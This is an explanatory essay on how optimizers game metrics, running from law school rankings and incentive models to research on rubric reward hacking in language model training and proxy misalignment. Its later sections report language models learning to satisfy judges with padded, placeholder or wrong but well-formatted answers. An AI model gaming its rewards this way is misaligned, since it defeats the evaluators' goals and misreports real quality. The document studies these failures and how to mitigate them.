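In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study a whole subject if they couldn't know which part of it the examiners would test. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea from Bentham to the English health service, which scored hospitals on published lists of performance indicators. After hospitals gamed these lists, Bevan and Hood recommended in 2004 making assessment more random and less transparent. They too compared this with an unseen exam, where the safest plan is to study the whole syllabus.

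Another of their examples is the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking of American law schools, a weighted sum with published weights. Some schools cut their full-time student numbers to raise their median admission test score. Others created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

One published rule was especially easy to exploit. If a school didn't report how many of its graduates had jobs at graduation, U.S. News took the figure for nine months later and subtracted 30 percentage points. NALP's *Law Schools Need to Be Ready for Further Changes* gives the example of a school with 92% employed after nine months, which got 62% for graduation. If its real figure was 50%, it gained 12 points by not reporting it. In the 2010 ranking, 74 schools, or 39% of those ranked, didn't report the figure, nearly double the number in 2005, according to the ABA Journal's *After a Blogger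 Questions ‘Rankings Malpractice,’ US News Makes a Secret Change*.

TaxProf Blog (2010) reported that U.S. News blamed the problem on being "totally transparent" about its method. It changed the rule and kept the new one secret until the ranking came out, so a school deciding whether to report could no longer calculate what it would gain by not reporting.

The U.S. News law school ranking is still partly secret. The April 2026 edition gave employment 33% of the weight, bar examination results 25% and reputation 25%, according to Above the Law (2026). But the employment figure combines 45 types of job, and U.S. News doesn't publish all their weights, as TaxProf Blog notes. It does say that full-time jobs that last at least a year and require a law licence get full credit, and that jobs that are both part-time and short-term get the least. A school can therefore tell which changes would raise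 its score, but not by how much.

U.S. News later dealt with missing data more directly. More than 60 schools joined a boycott that began in 2022, and U.S. News changed its method so that it no longer needed their cooperation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time*. A school can't gain by withholding a figure that the ranking doesn't need from it.

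### Why published weights fail in the model

Ederer and colleagues analyse a model with two tasks, illustrated here by a school teaching reading and arithmetic. Half of all schools find reading slightly easier to teach and half find arithmetic slightly easier, and only the school knows which subject it finds easier. Effort on the harder subject is λ times as burdensome as effort on the easier one. The designer wants both subjects taught and pays a bonus for each point on each metric.

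As in the earlier example with 12 hours to spend, a school teaches only one subject unless the bonus for its harder subject is exactly λ times the bonus for the other. But the designer doesn't know which subject is harder for that school.

Letting schools choose between two pay formulas, one for each kind of school, fails because each school prefers the formula meant for the other kind. That formula pays more for the subject the school finds easy. Adding a fixed payment to one formula doesn't help, since it makes that formula more attractive to both kinds. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of published linear formulas can get both kinds of school to teach both subjects, even if λ is only just above 1.

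### How a random draw balances effort

Now suppose the designer announces that she will toss a coin at the end of the year and pay for only one of the metrics. A school that taught only reading would get a large bonus or none. If it dislikes risk, it can insure itself by teaching both subjects. In the model, the difference between its two efforts is

ln λ / (rβ),

where β is the bonus per point and r measures how much the school dislikes risk. With λ = 1.1 and β = 1, the efforts are:

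| Dislike of risk (r) | Effort on easier subject | Effort on harder subject |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 or less | about 0.5 | 0 |

The designer can reduce the school's risk by paying a smaller bonus for the metric that the toss doesn't select, but this also gives the school less reason to balance its efforts.

Schools want compensation for risk, so choosing the rewarded metric at random costs the designer money. A school can remove most of the risk from the draw itself by balancing its effort across the two metrics, but the draw also makes random errors in the metrics matter more. If the errors are independent, paying a full bonus for one metric gives the school's pay twice the variance of paying half a bonus for each.

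A published formula is better than the draw if any of these conditions holds:

- the designer knows which subject each school finds easier;
- both subjects are equally easy, so the school has no reason to neglect either;
- the school doesn't dislike risk enough to teach both subjects;
- the designer doesn't value balance enough to justify the extra cost of the harder subject.

The draw tends to work better when schools have only a slight preference between subjects, dislike risk strongly, or work for a designer who values balance highly. It also does better when the metrics have small or highly correlated errors, because using both then does little to reduce the risk. In some extreme cases, such as when λ is barely above 1, the designer does almost as well with the draw as they would if they knew each school's easier subject.

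The designer can also decide which metric to reward after seeing the results. She would then have reason to reward the one on which the school did worse, since that costs her less. Ederer and colleagues found that this balances effort even better than a coin toss and imposes less risk.

Their comparison covers only linear pay formulas. They acknowledge that a published nonlinear formula could always give schools the same incentives as the draw at a lower cost, but they think it would be too complicated to describe and understand. Their model also assumes that all of a school's effort goes into teaching. A school can game the formula only by neglecting one subject, so the model can't show whether a draw discourages other tricks.

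### Optimisers that don't mind risk

Without a dislike of risk, random weights change nothing. Suppose the weights W₁ and W₂ are random and the school must choose an option before it learns them. Its expected score is

E[W₁m₁ + W₂m₂] = E[W₁]m₁ + E[W₂]m₂,

which is a weighted sum that uses the average weights. A *risk-neutral* school, which cares only about its expected score, therefore chooses as if the designer had published those averages. If the weights are fixed but secret, the school uses its best guess of them instead.

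On the harder menu, a fair coin toss that decides which metric counts gives these results:

| Option | Metrics | Expected score | Expected logarithm of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced work | (5, 5) | 5 | 1.61 |
| Push on metric 1 | (10, 2) | 6 | 1.50 |
| Push on metric 2 | (2, 10) | 6 | 1.50 |

A risk-neutral school picks a push, while a school with logarithmic utility, which values every doubling of its score equally, picks balanced work. The second school's expected utility is ½ ln m₁ + ½ ln m₂, or ½ ln(m₁m₂), so it ranks the options in the same order as the product rule.

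The designer could get a risk-neutral school to make the same choice without a gamble by publishing the product as the score, and in this case that nonlinear formula isn't complicated.

Changing the weights every year doesn't help if the school knows them in advance. Suppose the designer gives metric 1 a weight of 0.7 in odd years and 0.3 in even years. On the original menu, where balanced work scores (7, 7), the school chooses the push on metric 1 in odd years and the push on metric 2 in even years. The pupils get a true value of 2 every year. If a coin toss chose between the same weights after the school had committed to an option, even a risk-neutral school would choose balanced work, because its expected score would be 7 rather than 6. But publishing equal weights would have the same effect.

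### Rubric Dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried random weights in training language models with rubrics. The name comes from *dropout*, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question.
2. A cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, checks every answer against all the criteria in the question's rubric, which has nearly 30 on average.
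3. The program leaves out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, keeps at least three, and computes the weighted sum from the rest. It uses the same criteria for all 16 answers so that their scores are comparable.
4. Training then works as in the ProRubric experiment, and the next step uses a new random selection.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions. Every 20 steps, they tested each model on separate questions from HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Two judges graded the answers. The judge used in training gave the *proxy* score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, gave the *gold* score, which stood in for the true goal.

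Without dropout, the gold score of the largest medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. The table shows the average gold scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

| Subject and model size | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
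| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout had little effect on the best score a model reached, but it slowed the decline afterwards. In science, the 8B model's gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points, about three quarters as much, with half the criteria dropped. The difference persisted when the researchers trained the 8B models longer, for two full passes through the data.

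The largest gains in science were on criteria that require analysis. With half the criteria dropped, the 8B model met 55.9% of the criteria about comparisons at the end of training, compared with 41.9% without dropout. Answers from late in training without dropout were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every such answer ran to the length limit.

Dropping too many criteria also hurt performance. With 60% dropped, the 8B medical model's late gold score was 27.7, slightly worse than with no dropout.

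Almost all these results come from single training runs. When the researchers repeated the 4B medical run with half the criteria dropped, the repeat scored 23.1 rather than the original 26.2, which is about the same as without dropout. The medical gains may therefore be no larger than the normal variation between runs. The science gains for the 8B model are more convincing. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, a separate team (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) also found that dropout helped, with late gains of 1.3 to 4.2 points on four benchmarks for a 4B model.

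### Why leaving out criteria might help

A model in training resembles a risk-neutral school because it learns whatever raises its average reward. Yang and colleagues show that dropout hardly changes this average. Suppose an answer's lead over the average answer to the same question is the sum of its leads on each criterion, d₁ + … + dₙ, with the weights included. If the program drops each criterion with probability f, then:

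- the average lead is (1 − f)(d₁ + … + dₙ);
- the variance of the lead is f(1 − f)(d₁² + … + dₙ²).

Dropping a fraction f of the criteria at random multiplies every answer's average lead by the same factor, 1 − f, and training rescales the leads anyway, so only the variance can make a difference. Suppose one answer leads by 10 points on a single criterion and another leads by one point on each of ten. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 5 points on average. The first answer's lead is either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second's has a standard deviation of about 1.6.

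Dropout therefore makes the reward for satisfying a single criterion much less steady than the reward for a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that this slows the learning of shortcuts, but they regard it as an intuition, not an established explanation. The calculation is also approximate, because training divides the leads by their spread, which depends on the remaining criteria, so the average signal may still change a little.

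Dropout works less well if several criteria reward the same thing. One medical question was about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. Three of its 16 criteria were about the injury becoming rare in older children. If the program drops each criterion with a probability of one half, it drops all three only one time in eight, so a shortcut that satisfies them usually still earns some reward.

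*Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so it would drop all three criteria in this example together half the time. Its late gold scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout's in all six comparisons. The 2.8-point difference came from the 4B medical model, for which the researchers had two runs of each method. They compared the later run of each, but ordinary dropout scored higher in the earlier runs, 26.2 to 25.1.

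### Weights that respond to training

Other methods adjust the weights in response to how training is going. The multipliers in constrained training do this too, but within limits the designer sets. Yang and colleagues compared dropout with POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which a model's answers differ. In medicine, POW3R's late gold score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for fixed weights. Yang and colleagues think POW3R may have put more pressure on the criteria the model was learning to game. However, their version left out some of POW3R's smoothing, and POW3R beat fixed weights by about a point in the tests in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026).

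Giving more weight to a neglected metric can work well if the metric is reliable. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4B model on mathematics with equal weights for correct answers, correct format and suitable length. Within five steps, the model had learned to write short, correctly formatted answers that were wrong, and the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the reward for correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

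Yuan and colleagues' method, AMRP, gives more weight to metrics that are low, unstable or not improving. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed equal weights and 60.7% after training with AMRP. Fixed weights that counted accuracy twice as much as each of the other metrics gave 45.9%. But the equally weighted average of accuracy, format and length was higher with fixed equal weights (75.4) than with AMRP (66.8). AMRP's result is better only because correct answers matter more than format and length. Yuan and colleagues warn that their method doesn't check whether the metrics are valid.

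An adaptive rule can also make things worse if the optimiser reacts quickly. Suppose the designer gives 70% of the weight to whichever of the school's metrics was lower last year. On the original menu, a school that has just pushed reading will push arithmetic next, then reading again. It never chooses balanced work, as it would under fixed equal weights. A language model changes more gradually, so the weights on its metrics have a better chance of settling in between.

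The evidence for other adaptive methods is mixed:

- *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes two methods that consistently beat fixed weights. With two of the models tested, however, making answers shorter always made them less accurate.
- *SAW* (2026) adjusts the weights to the stage of training. In a test of using software tools, this mainly sped up early learning, and the final rewards were similar.
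- *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) reduces the weight of secondary rewards on a fixed schedule. Reducing it in a straight line gave the worst results of the schedules tested, with average accuracy 2.35 points lower, apparently because those rewards faded too soon.

Xia and colleagues got better results than dropout without any randomness or secrecy. They noticed that as a chat model's total score rose, its scores on criteria about being concise fell. Those criteria had little weight compared with the many others. Their method sorts the criteria into a few broad qualities, such as factual reliability and communication style. It compares the answers to each question on one quality at a time, then gives every quality equal weight, however many criteria it contains. The table shows average scores late in training:

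| Benchmark | Weighted sum | Dropout (better of two rates) | Equal weight for each quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

The two methods performed about equally well in medicine, where the rubrics already spread their weight more evenly. No weighting can correct a judge that gives credit for the wrong thing. In *MetaRubric* (2026), a judge sometimes still marked a criterion as met after the researchers had deleted the part of the answer that met it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues instead add new penalties when they find unwanted behaviour during training (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, 2026).

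### Fairness and predictability

A random draw can treat equally good schools differently. If one school scores (10, 2) and another (2, 10), a coin toss decides which of them gets five times the other's bonus. The toss doesn't affect the bonus of a school that scores (5, 5), but a school may have uneven scores for reasons other than gaming the metrics, such as a shortage of mathematics teachers.

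Secret weights make it harder for people to plan, or to check or challenge the result. The headline of MoneyLaw's *U.S. News* (2010) equated less transparency with more fairness, since the secret rule would stop schools from profiting by hiding their figures. The University of Kansas law school disagreed in *Changes to US News Employment Calculation Fail to Provide Necessary Nuance*, complaining that the change didn't give applicants the transparency they needed. A single employment figure can't show that six of the school's 2009 graduates weren't looking for work, for reasons that included raising a child and studying full-time for the bar examination.

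Secrecy may not last either, because every published ranking gives schools more data for estimating the formula. Choosing the weights after seeing the results avoids this, but it lets the designer favour a particular school, and outsiders could not easily tell.

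## Can any rule stop a trick that raises every metric at once?

No rule that always prefers higher scores can stop a trick that raises every metric at once. To stop it, the designer has to know something the scores don't show, such as how high an honest score can be, what good work looked like in the past, or what the metrics leave out. In practice, language models trained on rubrics have learned to write answers that meet more criteria of nearly every kind but are worse overall.

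### The dominance argument

Suppose the school gets hold of both test papers early and drills its pupils on the answers. This gives it a fourth option:

| Option | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced work | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Push on metric 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Push on metric 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Trick | 8 | 8 | 1 |

The trick dominates balanced work, although it is worth less to the pupils than anything else on the menu.

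Any rule that always ranks an option above the ones it dominates will rank the trick above balanced work, because the trick scores higher on every metric. A rule can't select an option if it ranks another available option higher, so it can't select balanced work when the trick is available. This is true however the rule combines the metrics and however many there are, as long as the trick raises all of them.

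The familiar rules behave as the proof predicts:

| Rule | Balanced work | Trick | What the rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 7 | 8 | The trick if w is between 0.25 and 0.75, otherwise a push |
| Product | 49 | 64 | The trick |
| Minimum | 7 | 8 | The trick |
| Lexical ordering, reading first | 7, then 7 | 8, then 8 | The push on metric 1 |
| Pareto set | Dominated | Undominated | The trick and both pushes |

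Changing the weights doesn't help either. With positive weights that add up to 1, the trick always scores 8 and balanced work always scores 7, so the school will choose the trick or a push, but never balanced work, however the weights change from year to year. Secret or random weights may even make the trick more attractive to a school that dislikes risk, because the trick guarantees a score of 8.

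Some rules that selected balanced work from the original menu now fail. If reading counts only up to a threshold of 7, balanced work and the trick tie on reading, and the trick scores higher on arithmetic. If the school maximises reading but requires at least 5 in arithmetic, it chooses the trick, which scores 8 in reading against 7 for balanced work.

The trick is an extreme case of an error that the metrics share. A new metric helps if the trick does badly on it. Suppose the trick beats balanced work by 16 to 14 on the equally weighted sum of two metrics. If balanced work scores 7 on a third metric and the trick scores 0, the trick no longer dominates, and balanced work wins by 21 to 16.

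### Rules that can still select balanced work

A rule can select balanced work from this menu only if it sometimes rejects a dominating option or uses more than the two scores. There are several ways to do this:

| Method | Result on this menu | What the designer must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid scores above 7.5, or aim for (7, 7) | Balanced work | What scores good teaching produces |
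| Pick at random among options that score at least 6 on both metrics | Balanced work half the time | What score is acceptable, and that most acceptable options are honest |
| Stay close to past practice | Balanced work, if the school did it before | An example of good work, and a way to measure distance from it |
| Use evidence from outside the metrics | Balanced work, if the evidence is accurate | A source of evidence that the trick can't influence |

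A target has to be fairly exact to stop the trick. If the school picks the option closest to the target, it will choose balanced work when the target is (7, 7) but the trick when the target is (8, 8). A cap has to forbid scores above 7, because if it only gives no credit for them, the two options tie. Either method would also reject a school that reached (8, 8) by teaching better. No rule based only on the scores can reject the trick without rejecting that school too, because the scores are the same.

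The random pick has an average true value of 4 here, better than the trick but worse than balanced work. It does better when there are many honest options. With 99 honest plans and one trick above the threshold, the chance of picking the trick is 1%. But a school that looks for tricks changes these odds.

### What happens to the things nobody measures

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) sets out the model that Neth discusses, in which attributes of the world compete for limited resources. A person wants more of every attribute, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world to raise the proxy.

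Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Community well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose that each attribute has a minimum of zero and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. The robot then takes it through these stages:

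| Revenue and engagement quality | Diversity and well-being | Proxy total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. The true total also rises at first, because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement, but ends below its starting value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could raise the proxy further by lowering it. This holds for any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it covers, so changing the weights or multiplying the metrics does not prevent it.

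Ending at the minimum isn't always a disaster. A second theorem gives two conditions under which the person's utility is sure to fall below any level one cares to name:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the possible states that reach this level form a closed and bounded set.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

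The first condition fails if two equally valuable attributes can total at most 10 and neither has a minimum. Moving resources from one to the other then never changes the total, no matter how much is moved. The condition holds if, among other things, each further gain in an attribute is worth less relative to the resources it uses. Armstrong likewise argued that diminishing returns are the reason to fear a proxy that leaves something out.

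### Updating the proxy as harm appears

One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute outside the proxy. If the proxy also assigns the right value to the attributes it includes, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the robot would have to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

The other remedy is to let the person inspect the world at regular intervals and change the proxy or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because a robot could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first inspection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the proxy. The person then repeats three steps:

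1. Work out how much each attribute is worth at present, relative to the resources it uses.
2. Build the proxy from the attributes that are worth most by this measure.
3. Let the robot make a small change, then inspect the world again.

In the example, revenue and engagement belong in the proxy at the start. Moving a small amount of resources from diversity, at 7, to revenue, at 1, raises revenue by seven times as much as it lowers diversity. This advantage shrinks as the values approach each other and disappears when all four reach 5, so the person should stop there. If the next inspection comes only when diversity has fallen to 1, the whole gain will have been lost.

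The guarantee therefore requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with how often the person inspects it. It also requires that the person can see the omitted attributes, including the community well-being that was too hard to put in the proxy, and that the robot does not interfere with the updates. If the person can also make the robot hold all other attributes fixed, a proxy rebuilt at each update from the most and least valuable attributes leads to the best possible state.

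Developers of language models already update rubrics during training. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, which keeps generating negative rules against newly detected kinds of gaming. *RARE* (2026) replaces only saturated criteria, those that no longer distinguish between answers. Replacing a saturated criterion restores a useful signal but reveals a trick only if the new criterion happens to cover that trick.

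### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

A training reward can go wrong because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on medical and science questions, using a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. Some training runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models from different companies then checked the results.

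To measure judge error, they looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Subject and judge | Share of new credit the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
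| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak judge, by the end the model was mostly learning to satisfy the judge without meeting the criterion. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge it kept nearly all of its gain. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

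The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the other judge, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit for meeting part of a criterion, for claims the answer only implied, and for related but different points. Adding a second judge with the same weaknesses would not remove these errors.

To find gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model trained with the strong judge against the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

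The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% to criteria that check for errors or forbid something. During training, the model's answers met more criteria of every kind except those that forbid something, which had 5% of the weight. This is close to the trick that scores (8, 8), because the answers improved on nearly everything the rubrics measured but got worse overall.

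In a comparison without rubrics, a better judge also reduced the decline in overall quality, by more than half in medicine and from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. But the judge could not penalise faults that the rubric did not mention.

Mahmoud and colleagues show that gaps in the rubric accompany the decline, but not that they cause it, because they did not test the effect of changing the rubrics. Each setting also had only one training run. The panel consists of language models, though its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human experts on another set of answers.

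### Missing criteria or addition?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes this explanation and attributes the loss of appropriateness to the weighted sum, since regrouping the same medical criteria recovered about a third of it. That experiment shows that addition causes some of the loss, but by the dominance argument, changing the rule can't repair all of it. A new rule helps only if the worse answer fails some criterion that the better one meets. If a long, padded answer meets every criterion that a short one meets and several more, no rule that rewards meeting criteria will prefer the short one.

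The paper's measurements support this. Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for raised the weighted-sum reward by 22.7 points out of 100 in medicine and 10.8 in science. It also lowered the answer's score on a separate redundancy measure by at least 25 points in every subject tested. ProRubric's failure clauses helped partly because they penalise faults that the original criteria leave out. Yu and colleagues, who also criticise adding scores together, likewise give no reward to answers that get stuck in repetition or mix languages.

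Grouping criteria also makes judging harder. In a third of the judge errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found, the judge marked a criterion as met when one of its several required parts was missing. A judge that must give a single verdict on a whole group is prone to the same mistake.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add the missing information and change the rule at the same time. Their reward, called FORK, works as follows:

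1. A language model splits the answer into sentences and marks which criteria each sentence helps to meet.
2. Each criterion has one point of credit, which the sentences that address it share equally. Three sentences that make the same point get a third each.
3. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for the answer.
4. The judge also checks whether each sentence is factually correct.
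5. *Precision* is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct.
6. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and coverage, the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

A harmonic mean penalizes imbalance between metrics. With equal weights, an answer with 80% coverage and 20% precision scores 0.32, while one with 50% coverage and 50% precision scores 0.5. A plain average would give both answers 0.5.

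The researchers used the same language model and medical questions as Mahmoud and colleagues, but a different training judge. In comparisons made without a rubric, the model's answers beat the untrained model's only 10.6% of the time after training on coverage alone, and 68.0% of the time with FORK. On HealthBench, FORK raised the win rate from 22.1% to 74.1%. Coverage stayed about the same, and the answers were much shorter.

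FORK also achieved higher precision than a weighted sum, even when the sum included the missing qualities, necessity and factual correctness, as two extra criteria. The comparison doesn't show whether the harmonic mean caused the higher precision, because FORK also checks every sentence instead of scoring the answer as a whole.

### Training against the worst plausible goal

A designer who can't list what the metrics miss may still know roughly how well they track the true goal in ordinary cases. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses this knowledge to train a system for the worst case. The method starts with a *reference policy*, a familiar way of behaving, and assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under it. Many possible true rewards fit this assumption, so the method looks for the policy whose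 worst result across all of them is best.

If both rewards have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, a new policy's worst possible true reward is

rP − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²).

P is the new policy's average proxy reward. D is the *chi-squared divergence*, which measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy. The first term favours a high proxy reward, and the second penalises unfamiliar behaviour, more heavily when the correlation is weaker.

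Suppose r is 0.7 and the school has always chosen its plan at random, with balanced work half the time and the trick 1% of the time. If a policy always chooses one plan that the reference policy chose with probability q, D is 1/q − 1:

| New policy | P | D | Worst possible true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always balanced work | 0.9 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Always the trick | 1.5 | 99 | −5.97 |

The method chooses balanced work even though the trick has the higher proxy reward, because it also accounts for how unusual the trick is, which the scores don't measure. If the assumption about the correlation is right, balanced work is sure to be better than the school's past average.

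Liu and colleagues tested the method in four simulations and on a language model. They compared it with ORPO, an earlier method that maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. In the table, the reference policy scores zero:

| Test | True reward, ORPO | True reward, new method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
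| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The new method had the better worst case in every test. On the true reward that the researchers had set, it did worse than ORPO in three of the five. In the pandemic simulation, ORPO scored below the reference policy and the new method scored above it. The worst cases are calculated for hypothetical rewards and leave out situations that the reference policy never reached. Part of the improvement came from estimating the departure from the reference policy more accurately, which also improved ORPO's worst case in most of the simulations.

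A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and trains against the worst weights. This made it less cautious, and it earned a true reward of 3.7 in the pandemic simulation. But when the researchers let the true reward depend on features missing from training, its worst-case reward fell from 0.65 to −0.17 in the pandemic simulation and from 0.20 to −0.12 in traffic. The dominance argument explains this weakness, because a trick that raises every known feature scores higher under any set of non-negative weights, including the worst.

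Both versions depend on the choice of r. In the tomato simulation, the reference policy earned a true reward of 5.96 before rescaling. The first version earned 8.24 with r set to 0.4, but only 0.13 with r at 0.1 and 0.37 with r at 0.9. Liu and colleagues picked the value that gave the best worst-case result in each test, and acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it when the correlation is unknown. They suggest estimating it from a sample of cases with a measured true reward.
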